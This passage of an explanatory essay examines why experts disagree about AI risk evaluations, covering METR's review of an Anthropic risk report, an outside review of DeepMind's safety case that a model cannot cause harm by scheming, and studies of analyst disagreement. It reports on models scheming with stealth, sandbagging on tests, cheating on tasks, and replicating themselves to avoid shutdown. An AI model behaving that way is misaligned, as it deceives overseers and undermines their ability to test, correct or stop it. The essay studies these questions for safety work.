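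GPT-4 is out of date, but the objection to the study still applies to newer studies. Critics, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, thought the test was too strict because OpenAI had corrected for the number of comparisons it made. Researchers usually make this correction because anyone who makes many comparisons will find some differences by luck. If a model has no effect on any of ten independent outcomes, the chance of at least one "significant" difference at the 5% level is still about 40%. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each of the ten outcomes must be significant at the 0.5% level.

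The correction makes a study more likely to miss a real effect. A study with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of a given size at the 5% level has only about a 50% chance at the 0.5% level. In a drug trial, where the effect is that the drug works, a stricter threshold protects patients from useless drugs, but in an uplift study the effect is the danger, so the same threshold makes the danger easier to overlook.

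This doesn't show that OpenAI should have used no correction, because false alarms do harm too. Douglas discusses tests of whether dioxins, which are industrial pollutants, cause cancer in animals, and writes that too many false alarms lead to overregulation, which burdens industry, while too many misses lead to underregulation, which harms public health. A given study can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

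Researchers can reduce both errors by collecting more data, but this may be expensive. Douglas cites a cost of about $3 million for a two-year cancer study with 200 rats. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) describes a proposal by Commission staff to judge AI evaluations by the EU's legal principle of proportionality. Under the proposal, an evaluation should provide enough information about a specific risk, it should be the least burdensome test that can provide comparable information, and the information should justify the burden. The last condition again requires someone to decide how much a better chance of avoiding a mistake is worth.

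### Absolute and marginal risk

People who agree on the burden of proof may still apply it to different risks. Some may apply it to absolute risk, which is all the risk that comes with a model, and others to marginal risk, which is what the model adds to the risk that would exist anyway, given the other models available.

Suppose a group of attackers has a 3% chance of success without AI. Three companies then release equally capable models, and access to any one of them raises the chance to 10%. Together the models add seven percentage points of risk, but each adds no marginal risk while the other two are available, because the attackers could use one of those instead. If all three companies consider only marginal risk, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would not reduce the risk. But if one company considers only absolute risk, it might withhold its model and deprive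 people of the benefits without making anyone safer.

Part of this is factual, since the attackers might find one company's model easier to use, or the other companies might withdraw theirs. People who agree on those facts can still disagree about whether a company shares responsibility for a risk it couldn't have prevented alone. The answer may also depend on who is deciding. A regulator with authority over all three companies can prevent the seven-point increase, so it has more reason than any one company to consider the total.

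Developers can report both absolute and marginal risk, as Anthropic did in its August 2026 report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) welcomes this. Readers can then apply whichever measure they think is right, though they still have to trust Anthropic's estimates.

### The case for leaving values to decision-makers

If values affect whether evidence is sufficient, perhaps evaluators should report the evidence and let someone else decide. Jeffrey argued that scientists should only give the probabilities of hypotheses, not accept or reject them, because how bad a mistake would be depends on what people do with the hypothesis. Suppose tests suggest that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The evidence may be good enough for vaccinating pet monkeys but not children, and the hypothesis doesn't specify who will get the vaccine. So scientists can't set a single level of confidence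 for accepting it.

An AI model can have several uses too. Suppose an evaluator estimates a 5% chance that a model could help a novice make a pathogen. A developer might accept at most a 1% chance for public release and 20% for release to vetted vaccine laboratories. The developer could make both decisions from the estimate, but not from a report that only called the model "dangerous" or "safe". The estimate also lets Ana and Ben see that they agree about the model.

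An evaluator who can't justify an exact probability can make a weaker claim. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, advises its authors to give an order of magnitude when the evidence doesn't support a numerical range. An evaluator could report that a model failed 20 attempts with a certain set of tools, and that nobody had tested it with better ones. Defenders of value-free science think such hedging lets scientists avoid moral judgements in what they report, because they then claim only what is beyond reasonable doubt.

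Risk standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) divide the work in a similar way. They separate risk analysis from risk evaluation, a distinction Ziosi and colleagues adopt, and an organisation following them sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the start. In principle, an analyst could estimate the risk without knowing how much of it anyone would accept.

Anthropic's August 2026 report shows the advantage of keeping the two separate. According to thezvi, the report's arguments led to the conclusion that the risk from misaligned models was "very low", but Anthropic rated it "low" because of increased uncertainty. Readers who think this is too cautious, or not cautious enough, can see the adjustment and make their own. thezvi agrees with the higher rating but disputes some of the arguments, including the claim that Anthropic has considered enough ways a model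 could cause harm.

### How values enter the methods

Rudner anticipated the objection that scientists could report only probabilities. He replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%. This reply is weak, because a scientist can state a degree of belief without first accepting a further claim about it. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, thinks critics were right to attack Rudner's argument but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. She thinks they can't avoid value judgements when they communicate their results. For example, an evaluator with only a vague impression of the risk may have to choose between "low" and "moderate" on an official form, and which word they should choose depends partly on which error would be worse.

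Douglas has a stronger reply, which is that scientists face inductive risk well before they reach a conclusion. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats given dioxin for two years. Pathologists examined the same liver slides from the female rats at least three times and counted a different number of tumours each time. The first examination was for the original study, the second was for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and another was at the request of the paper industry in 1990. In the 1990 review, seven pathologists voted and described agreement among any four of them as a consensus. The new count led Maine to relax its regulations.

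Pathologists must choose which error to risk when they classify a borderline slide. Counting all such slides as cancer will tend to exaggerate the danger, and counting none will tend to understate it. Douglas doesn't show that the pathologists' values caused the different counts, and a new system for classifying liver abnormalities, introduced in the 1980s, may explain some of the change. But the case shows that experts sometimes need judgement to produce what later looks like data. Someone who receives only the final count can't remove that judgement by applying their own values to it.

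Hiding the dose from the pathologists would have helped only partly. A pathologist could recognise the livers of rats on the two higher doses by visible signs of poisoning, and most borderline cases came from those groups. Blinding the graders in an uplift study may also help only partly if they can tell which protocols a participant wrote with a model's help.

Values can also affect how scientists interpret a result that everyone accepts. In a dioxin study, rats given the lowest dose didn't have significantly more tumours than rats given none. Some scientists inferred that dioxin is harmless below a certain dose. Others replied that a study with 50 rats per group couldn't detect a 1% increase in cancer, so the dose might only have seemed safe because the study was too small. Douglas reports that countries that assumed a safe dose permitted about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment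 as countries that didn't. Evaluators make a similar choice when a model fails every task and they must decide whether it lacks the capability or their test was too weak to detect it.

The ISO process has this problem too. Ziosi and colleagues note that the planning stage, which comes before any analysis, determines which impacts an organisation emphasises and which tools it uses. The standards also define risk differently. ISO 31000, a general standard, includes opportunities as well as negative consequences, while Guide 51, which covers safety, considers only the probability and severity of harm. An analyst using ISO 31000 could therefore include a model's benefits for medicine in the risk analysis, while one using Guide 51 would leave them to whoever decides whether the risk is acceptable.

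Probabilities also need a well-defined event. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) points out that even a forecast of a 40% chance of rain doesn't make clear exactly what has a 40% chance of happening. "A 5% chance that the model is dangerous" is vaguer still. It could mean a 5% chance that at least one novice succeeds within a year, or that an average novice's success rate doubles. To choose between them, an evaluator needs to know something about which outcomes matter to the people who will use the estimate.

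Defenders of value-free science can answer part of this by asking evaluators to publish results for every reasonable choice, as METR did with its three ways of scoring cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol. That works well for a few important choices, but ten choices with two options each would produce 1,024 versions of the result, and evaluators make many choices without noticing them. Defenders can also argue, more modestly, that scientists should avoid value judgements as far as they can. Dressel's *Inductive risk* discusses value-freedom as an ideal of this kind. Examples like the rat livers don't refute it, because people can have good reason to approach an ideal they can't fully reach.

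In her dissertation, *The Use of Science in Policy-Making*, Douglas concludes instead that nobody can claim risk assessment is free of values and that the regulatory process must change to take account of this. The two sides could still agree on much of the practice, such as reporting probabilities where evaluators can justify them and disclosing the choices that affected the result. They disagree about the judgements that remain. Someone who accepts the ideal will want evaluators to keep their moral views out of borderline cases as far as possible, perhaps by following a convention. Douglas would have them consider the consequences of each error, because a convention also favours one error over the other.

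If evaluators do consider the consequences, someone has to decide whose values they should use. Gasiola and colleagues discuss this problem in relation to the EU's AI Act, which bases a company's obligations on the risk its system poses. They write that the Act has come with no specific method for calculating that risk, and they regard the choice of method as political. They use the term "risk hacking" for what companies may do if they make the choice themselves, which is to pick a method that puts their systems in a lower risk category. An outside evaluator has less commercial reason to do this, but has no obvious authority to decide how much risk the public should accept.

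## What have outside reviewers disputed in developers' own evidence?

Outside evaluators can check whether a developer's evidence supports its conclusion, even though they may have no authority to decide how much risk the public should accept. METR did this for one section of Anthropic's February risk report, in a review published on 8 May 2026. In that section, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any of Anthropic's less capable models, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that the evidence in the report was inadequate to establish this.

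### Anthropic's case for very low risk

According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), automated research could upset the balance of power between countries, and humanity could lose control over civilisation if the AI doing the research had dangerous goals. Anthropic thought outcomes on this scale were at least plausible once AI could automate nearly everything people do to advance research in key fields. It argued that Opus 4.6 was not at or very close to that point.

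Anthropic argued that if Opus 4.6 couldn't replace an entry-level researcher at the company, it couldn't replace the whole research staff. Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for other fields because it knew AI research best. It reasoned that if AI research was still far from automated, the risk from automated research in general was low for now.

Anthropic's automated tests no longer gave much support to the first step. Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal set. In another, which included scaled-down versions of Anthropic's own research projects, it scored 0.613. Anthropic had treated scores below 0.6 as ruling out equivalence to an entry-level researcher, a cut-off the tests' designer had chosen by judgement. Because Opus 4.6 scored above that cut-off, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

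Anthropic was open about much of this. It wrote that ruling out equivalence to an entry-level researcher was harder than for earlier models. It also estimated, with low confidence, that its models had improved at a fairly steady exponential pace over the past year.

### The survey of 16 staff

Anthropic asked whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and supporting software. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Eleven people chose it at first, and five gave other answers.

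Anthropic then messaged the five directly. It reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The risk report gave the result as "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

METR found this inaccurate because one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be a good reason to disregard the original answer, but the person still hadn't given a new one. The correct count was 15 people who put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one who gave no direct answer.

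Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk. Following up was sensible, because someone who misunderstands a threshold may disagree about the wording rather than about the model. But if two of the other 11 had imagined a harder threshold than Anthropic meant, nobody would have found out. The follow-up could therefore make the model look less capable, but not more.

METR also worried that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than in a survey. It had seen only summaries of the messages, but these gave it no reason to suspect strong pressure, and it classed the problem as minor. METR thought the survey's wording might also encourage staff to understate what the model could do. The title mentioned ASL-4, Anthropic's next level of safeguards, and the crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect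 to see" within three months.

The lowest answer option was a more serious problem, because someone who thought the chance was 1% and someone who thought it was 49% would both have ticked it. More respondents would not have helped. Even if 1,600 people had ticked that option, all of them might have thought the chance was 49%.

A larger survey would have reduced a different uncertainty, about how many of Anthropic's staff shared the view. If the 15 respondents had been a random sample, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the share of staff who would give a higher answer would be about 18%. With 100 such answers, it would be 3%. METR classed the small sample as a minor issue and the coarse answers as a significant one.

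METR doubted that exact percentages from staff would be reliable either. Its randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had made it sceptical that people can accurately judge AI's effects on their own work. It especially doubted that staff who had spent little time using a model could judge the most it could do with better tools. Anthropic acknowledged that some survey answers drew on experience with unfinished versions of Opus 4.6.

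Some of the staff's other answers supported Anthropic's conclusion without requiring anyone to estimate a probability. Staff reported that the model couldn't manage week-long, ambiguous tasks by itself and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities. An entry-level researcher with both problems would need a lot of supervision.

### METR's three ratings

METR rated Anthropic's main claims separately for adequacy of information, analytical rigour and agreement. Information was adequate if Anthropic explained its evidence clearly and left no ambiguity that it could easily have removed. Analytical rigour depended on whether the reasoning supported the claim and whether Anthropic was realistic about how strong its evidence was. For agreement, METR asked whether evidence from any source strongly supported the claim, so it could agree with Anthropic for reasons that Anthropic hadn't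 given.

The ratings below come from METR's updated review, which assumes that Anthropic will make certain corrections. METR didn't rate the information for every claim.

| Anthropic's claim | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at or very close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not rated | Uncertain |
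| The risk of catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| The risk would still be very low if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not rated | Agree |
| If Anthropic becomes less confident, its reports must become more comprehensive | Sufficient | Not rated | Agree |

METR calls an issue "significant" if it creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim but doesn't affect the report's main conclusion, and "critical" if it is severe enough to make METR disagree with that conclusion. METR found no critical issues. But it said that without outside evidence it would probably have asked for much more information, and would have called some issues critical if Anthropic's answers hadn't been reassuring enough. METR's rating of a flaw therefore depended partly on what else it knew about the model, and a reader with only Anthropic's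 report could reasonably regard the same flaw as critical.

METR's disagreement with Anthropic is clearest in the second row. METR accepted that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research and that the risk was very low, but it wasn't sure that the first claim was enough reason to believe the second.

### Full automation or acceleration?

METR was doubtful partly because AI might greatly accelerate research without fully automating it. In its example, AI systems do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results, while people still choose the overall direction. If choosing the direction takes a tenth of the researchers' time and AI does everything else almost instantly, they would work about ten times as fast, provided nothing else held them up, such as a shortage of computing power. Anthropic could then truthfully say that AI had not fully automated its research, even though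 the danger from very rapid progress could still be present.

METR and Anthropic were asking about different capabilities, so they seem to disagree about how to define the danger, but METR's objection could also be that Anthropic hadn't fully argued for its own claim. In its recommendations for the industry, in the same report, Anthropic defined the dangerous capability more broadly, as being able to "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams. It concluded that its models fell short of this too, although most of its argument was about full automation. Someone could therefore agree with METR's objection without giving up Anthropic's view of the danger.

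Anthropic had some evidence about acceleration. It tentatively found that progress had been steady, and staff in the survey estimated that the model had raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. If the median was right, a typical respondent was working twice as fast, though Anthropic's research as a whole may have sped up by less. METR's doubts about calibration also apply to these estimates. Many staff reported working faster even though the model couldn't replace one junior researcher.

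The difference between automation and acceleration mattered more for later models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic saw signs that its models' ability to conduct automated research was accelerating. The later dispute over Anthropic's research threshold was about whether AI had doubled the pace of research, which it could do without fully automating it. None of this shows that Opus 4.6 was dangerous in February.

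### Sorting the objections

METR classified its objections by severity and by whether they concerned information or reasoning. They can also be sorted by the source of the disagreement:

| Objection | METR's severity | Source of disagreement | What could resolve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" | Significant | Reporting error | Correct the statement |
| Anthropic left out the word "modest" when describing the survey question | Minor | Reporting error | Add the word |
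| Only 16 people responded | Minor | Factual uncertainty | Survey more staff |
| The lowest answer covered everything below 50% | Significant | Factual uncertainty | Let staff give any percentage |
| Staff may be poorly calibrated | Significant | Factual uncertainty | Compare their past forecasts with what happened |
| The wording may have encouraged low answers | Minor | Factual uncertainty | Use neutral wording |
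| The follow-up may have biased the answers | Minor | Factual uncertainty | Follow up with everyone in the same way |
| AI could greatly accelerate research without fully automating it | Significant | Difference of frame | Agree on which capabilities matter |
| Anthropic didn't argue for using AI research as an early proxy | Significant | Difference over adequate support | Give an argument that compares fields |

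Survey respondents were asked what Opus 4.6 could do with "modest" improvements to its supporting software. Someone could doubt that modest improvements would be enough and still think large ones would. By leaving out the word "modest", Anthropic made the survey result sound slightly stronger than it was.

METR expected Anthropic to correct both reporting errors, so it wrote one review of the report as it stood in April and another that assumed the corrections. In the second review, METR had no remaining objection to how Anthropic presented its evidence, but its assessment of the reasoning was otherwise unchanged, as was its overall verdict. Corrections can settle a disagreement about what staff answered, but they don't make the answers more informative.

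The last objection in the table concerns Anthropic's assumption about which fields AI would automate first. METR thought the assumption was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it, ideally with evidence comparing AI research with other fields, such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic and METR could agree about which field comes first and still disagree about whether a company may assume it in a risk report.

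The factual objections also depend partly on how strong the evidence must be to support the developer's claim. METR suggested adding a survey answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)". An exact percentage would show how likely staff thought it was that the model could replace a junior researcher, but not how low that percentage must be for the risk to count as "very low". Someone who thought 10% was low enough would accept weaker evidence from the survey than METR would.

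### Why METR agreed with the conclusion

METR agreed with Anthropic largely because of evidence from outside the report. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and it noted that the model had been in public use for months without any credible reports of it substantially automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also sent METR further information, including examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it. METR considered this meaningful evidence of lower risk, but still needed the outside evidence to conclude that the risk was very low.

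The months of public use are fairly strong evidence against full automation of research, since a model that could do all the research in an important field would be hard to overlook. They are weaker evidence that the model isn't speeding up research inside a single company, which outsiders might not notice.

Anthropic also couldn't have had this evidence when it wrote its report in February, so METR's agreement in May supports the conclusion but doesn't show that Anthropic had enough evidence for it at the time. Anthropic could fairly reply that people who worked with the model every day were well placed to judge it, and that later evidence supported them. But a developer can reach a correct conclusion from weak evidence, and the same method might then fail with a more capable model. METR recommended that Anthropic also track earlier signs of faster progress, such as gains in the efficiency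 of its algorithms and spending on AI research.

### A safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

A second review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026), examined Google DeepMind's published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. This one was meant to show that the model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend.

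DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need two abilities to cause severe harm. One was stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and the other was situational awareness, roughly an understanding of what it is and what circumstances it is in. DeepMind then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of them. If H stands for severe harm through scheming, S for sufficient stealth and A for sufficient situational awareness, the argument is

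$$H \Rightarrow (S \wedge A), \qquad \neg S \vee \neg A \qquad \text{therefore} \qquad \neg H$$

The argument is logically valid, but someone could doubt either that severe harm requires both abilities or that the model lacks one of them. DeepMind's tests provide evidence only about whether the model has the abilities, so even perfect tests wouldn't show that a model needs top human-level stealth to cause severe harm.

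### Objections to the measurements

Barrett and colleagues thought the tests moderately supported narrow claims, such as the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't robustly show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed. They thought the tests only weakly supported the claim that the model would lack such stealth in actual use. They reached the same verdict on situational awareness.

Outside reviewers of DeepMind's evidence thought the situational-awareness tests covered too narrow a range of behaviour, and that the stealth tests were less independent of each other than their number suggested. They also objected that DeepMind hadn't shown that the model wasn't sandbagging. These objections are mostly about missing facts, and broader, more realistic tests could answer some of them. The reviewers considered using likelihood ratios to quantify the evidence, but decided that the inputs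 would be too subjective.

More testing of this kind would not resolve one of the reviewers' objections. DeepMind claimed that the model lacked a dangerous ability, but tests show only how a model behaves on particular tasks. Drawing on experience in other safety-critical industries, Barrett and colleagues argued that behavioural tests alone can't justify a high-stakes decision to deploy a system whose inner workings nobody understands. This is a disagreement about what counts as adequate support, and the objection, if accepted, would also apply to most of the evaluations that other developers rely on.

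### Objections to the scope

The reviewers also objected that DeepMind's safety case didn't define "severe harm". They had to choose their own definition, a single incident with losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Elsewhere, DeepMind had written that society, not the company, should decide whether a harm is severe. Barrett and colleagues replied that without a consensus in society, DeepMind had to say what scale of harm its argument covered.

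The reviewers also couldn't tell what DeepMind meant by "internal deployment". It could mean use by a few research teams, where mistakes might be fairly easy to contain, or use throughout Google, where the model could be available to about 185,000 employees and involved in products such as Search and Android. It was also unclear whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, and whether the safety case covered people deliberately misusing a model that was also scheming. The tests might be equally good under all of these readings, but the meaning of the conclusion would change.

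DeepMind supported its claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth partly by analogy with employees, arguing that ordinary oversight prevents all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company. Barrett and colleagues offered two accidents as counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, causing losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012, faulty trading software at Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

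The CrowdStrike example is stronger, because Knight Capital's reported loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. DeepMind could also answer that accidents don't show that someone could plan such harm without getting caught. But a deliberate change could look just like a mistake, so the CrowdStrike outage is still a good reason to doubt that an AI would need exceptional stealth.

How much weight these objections deserve depends partly on the purpose of DeepMind's safety case. Barrett and colleagues couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or had published it only as exploratory research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision and, to counter the developer's bias towards its own conclusion, set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. A missing analysis of how the model might cause harm is a serious gap by that standard, but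 it might be a reasonable omission in an exploratory paper.

Barrett and colleagues credited DeepMind with stating its argument clearly, acknowledging some of its weaknesses and publishing its tests for others to use. They attributed the gaps they found to the current state of the field rather than to DeepMind in particular. These gaps don't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could cause severe harm.

### What the reviews share, and how few there are

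METR and Barrett's team both seriously objected to drawing broad claims about risk from limited findings about a model. Anthropic used staff opinions about a junior researcher's job to draw conclusions about research in every field, and DeepMind used performance on its own tasks to draw conclusions about safety in actual use. Better data would have helped with parts of both arguments, but the reviewers also wanted a clearer or wider account of how harm could occur.

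The reviewers had different levels of access. METR exchanged questions and drafts with Anthropic for weeks and saw unpublished material, under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication. Barrett and colleagues worked almost entirely from public documents. They found no analysis of possible routes to harm, and couldn't tell whether DeepMind had never done one or hadn't published it. Some of their objections might therefore disappear if DeepMind released more material.

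Few reviews of this kind exist. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) appeared in October 2025, and METR (2026) followed in March with a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. Barrett and colleagues knew of no closer precedent for their own review. All three reviews concern Anthropic, which chose to publish detailed arguments, so the evidence they examine may not be typical of the industry. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, but companies including Anthropic have given it free access to models.

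Reviews are also slow. Barrett's team spent about four person-months on one round and published in April 2026, ten months after the date on Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card. METR's review of Opus 4.6 took about two months, and by the time it appeared, Anthropic had a more capable model, Mythos Preview, to which the review didn't apply.

Even a thorough review may cover only part of a report. METR's review of Anthropic's February report didn't cover the two sections on chemical and biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a problem in that area, which Anthropic disclosed in August. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models from helping to build biological weapons didn't run on its platforms for collecting human feedback, which gave about 50,000 people access to the models. The filters were off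 when Anthropic published the report and METR began its review, though reviewing the weapons sections might not have revealed this.

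## What have studies found about why experts disagree?

METR's review and Barrett's each concern one developer's argument, and two cases are too few to show how often experts disagree because of missing facts rather than definitions, frames or values. Researchers have tried to measure this by giving many teams the same data, asking opponents what would change their minds, and breaking arguments into premises. Most of this work isn't about capability evaluations, so the findings may not fully apply to them.

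### Different results from identical data

If experts disagreed only because they had different data, teams with the same data and the same question would get the same answer. In *Many analysts, one data set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 61 analysts in 29 teams the same data set and asked whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones.

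The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. If light-skinned players got 5 red cards per 1,000 appearances, dark-skinned players would get about 4.5 on the lowest estimate, 6.5 on the median and 14.5 on the highest. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias against dark-skinned players, and nine did not. Differences in the quality of the analyses, as rated by peers, did not explain the spread. Silberzahn and colleagues concluded that such variation may be hard to avoid, even among experts with honest intentions.

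Some of the spread could be interpretive, because the question can be read in more than one way. One analyst could compare all players, while another compares only players in the same position. If dark-skinned players more often played in positions that draw red cards, the two analysts would get different numbers, and both could have correctly answered the question they asked.

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) tried to trace such differences to the choices behind them. They had 161 researchers in 73 teams use the same international survey data to test whether more immigration reduces public support for government social policies. The teams' estimates ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones.

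In an earlier version, *Observing Many Researchers Using the Same Data and Hypothesis* (2021), 107 decisions that the organisers recorded across the teams together explained at most 2.6% of the variance in the estimated effects, and 10% of the variation in the teams' conclusions. The researchers' expertise, prior beliefs and attitudes explained even less. In the published version, more than 95% of the variance in the numerical results also remained unexplained.

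Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so explaining 2.6% of it multiplies the typical distance by

$$\sqrt{1 - 0.026} \approx 0.987$$

Using all the recorded decisions to predict a team's estimate would reduce the typical error by only about 1.3% compared with always guessing the average.

The teams' choices still determined their results, since a team that reruns its own code on the same data should get the same number. But the effect of one choice can depend on another. Suppose each team decides whether to drop small countries and whether to adjust for income. If doing both or neither gives an effect of +1, and doing only one gives −1, the two choices together determine the result, but neither predicts anything by itself. The organisers may also have missed decisions that the teams made without noticing.

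People with the same data, definitions and values can therefore still get different numbers, because of small decisions that none of them would think to mention. Someone who saw only the final numbers might mistakenly look for a conflict of values.

A developer and an auditor who both have the full logs of an evaluation could get different results by analyzing them differently. Even one team can get different results from its own data. Hong and colleagues' planned analysis of their laboratory trial and the pooled analysis they added later pointed in opposite directions, though the two measured different outcomes.

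The amount of variation is less likely to carry over to capability evaluations. Survey data leave analysts many ways to separate the effect of immigration from other differences between countries, while an uplift trial largely isolates the effect it measures by assigning people to groups at random. In a capability evaluation, a single known choice can also explain much of the variation. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol varied more than twentyfold depending only on how cheating was scored.

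### Sceptics and worried experts in the same study

Before 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of predicting events, put it at 0.38%. To find out why the two groups disagreed, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, organised an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to identify what evidence would change their minds.

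The study ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023, soon after the release of GPT-4. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction below 1%. The organisers expected the 11 concerned participants, who were AI safety researchers and other researchers familiar with AI, to give more than a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

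Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes, in this case questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their forecasts for 2100. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and the organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions.

The groups barely converged. The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle, since each group could summarise the other's best arguments well.

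### How much would a crux settle?

A crux is valuable if its answer is uncertain and would change someone's forecast. Let U be the catastrophe and C the event in the crux question. The scores that Rosenberg and colleagues report match a standard formula from information theory:

$$\text{value} = H(P(U)) - \big[P(C)\,H(P(U \mid C)) + P(\neg C)\,H(P(U \mid \neg C))\big]$$

Here H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which measures the uncertainty of a person who assigns probability p. The formula is the person's current uncertainty minus the uncertainty they expect to have after learning the answer.

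In one example, Alice gives the catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will replicate itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Her forecast would rise to 28% if that happened and fall to 15.7% if it didn't. By this measure, the answer would give her only about 2% of the information she would get from learning whether the catastrophe would happen, even though the question sounds important. For the real participants' own best questions, the median was about 5% in the concerned group and 10% among the sceptics.

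Rosenberg and colleagues also scored questions by how much an answer would reduce the disagreement between two people. The highest-scoring question was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could replicate autonomously, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. For the median pair of opponents, the answer would be expected to narrow the gap by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48.

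A question can resolve much more of a disagreement if people disagree about whether something will happen but agree about what it would mean. Suppose Alice now gives extinction a 1% chance and Bob gives it 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused extremely fast economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% if it didn't. They differ almost entirely because Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%, so learning whether it happened would bring them nearly into agreement.

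The sceptics and the concerned group disagreed about both parts of the METR question. The median concerned participant gave METR a 25% chance of making the dangerous finding, and the median sceptic gave it 1%. If METR did make the finding, the median forecasts of catastrophe would be 25% for the concerned group and 1% for the sceptics, still a gap of 24 points. Most of their disagreement would have remained even if both groups had accepted a capability evaluation.

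Expected changes are also small partly because of arithmetic. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising that forecast to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The organisers acknowledge that they may also have missed better questions.

Although most of the gap would remain in 2030, the disagreement isn't interpretive by the test of full knowledge, because both groups were forecasting the same well-defined event and the facts would eventually show who was right. It looks more like a difference in priors, since the groups had discussed much of the same evidence. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group tended to start from the extinctions that followed the arrival of humans on most continents.

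The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggested that this might come from the group's position on AI rather than a general preference for theory. People who predict a break with historical precedent have to explain why it would happen and can't just point to the record, as people who expect no break can. The study covered only one topic, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

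The study is also weak evidence about values, since the organisers asked how likely a catastrophe was, not how much risk would be acceptable. One sceptic thought a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". If the highest risk two people would accept is below 1%, they could agree on a policy even if one forecast 1% and the other 25%.

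The 5% figure comes from 22 people whom the organisers chose partly because they disagreed, and who each spent only about ten minutes on most of the questions. It is weak evidence of how much a test result would narrow a dispute between a developer and an auditor over one model. For each group, the most informative question due by 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds, and this finding may be more relevant to audits. The sceptics trusted superforecasters, and the concerned group trusted AI alignment researchers. If developers and critics respond in the same way, an auditor's conclusion may persuade only the side that already trusts the auditor.

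### Will models reach this level, and how dangerous would that be?

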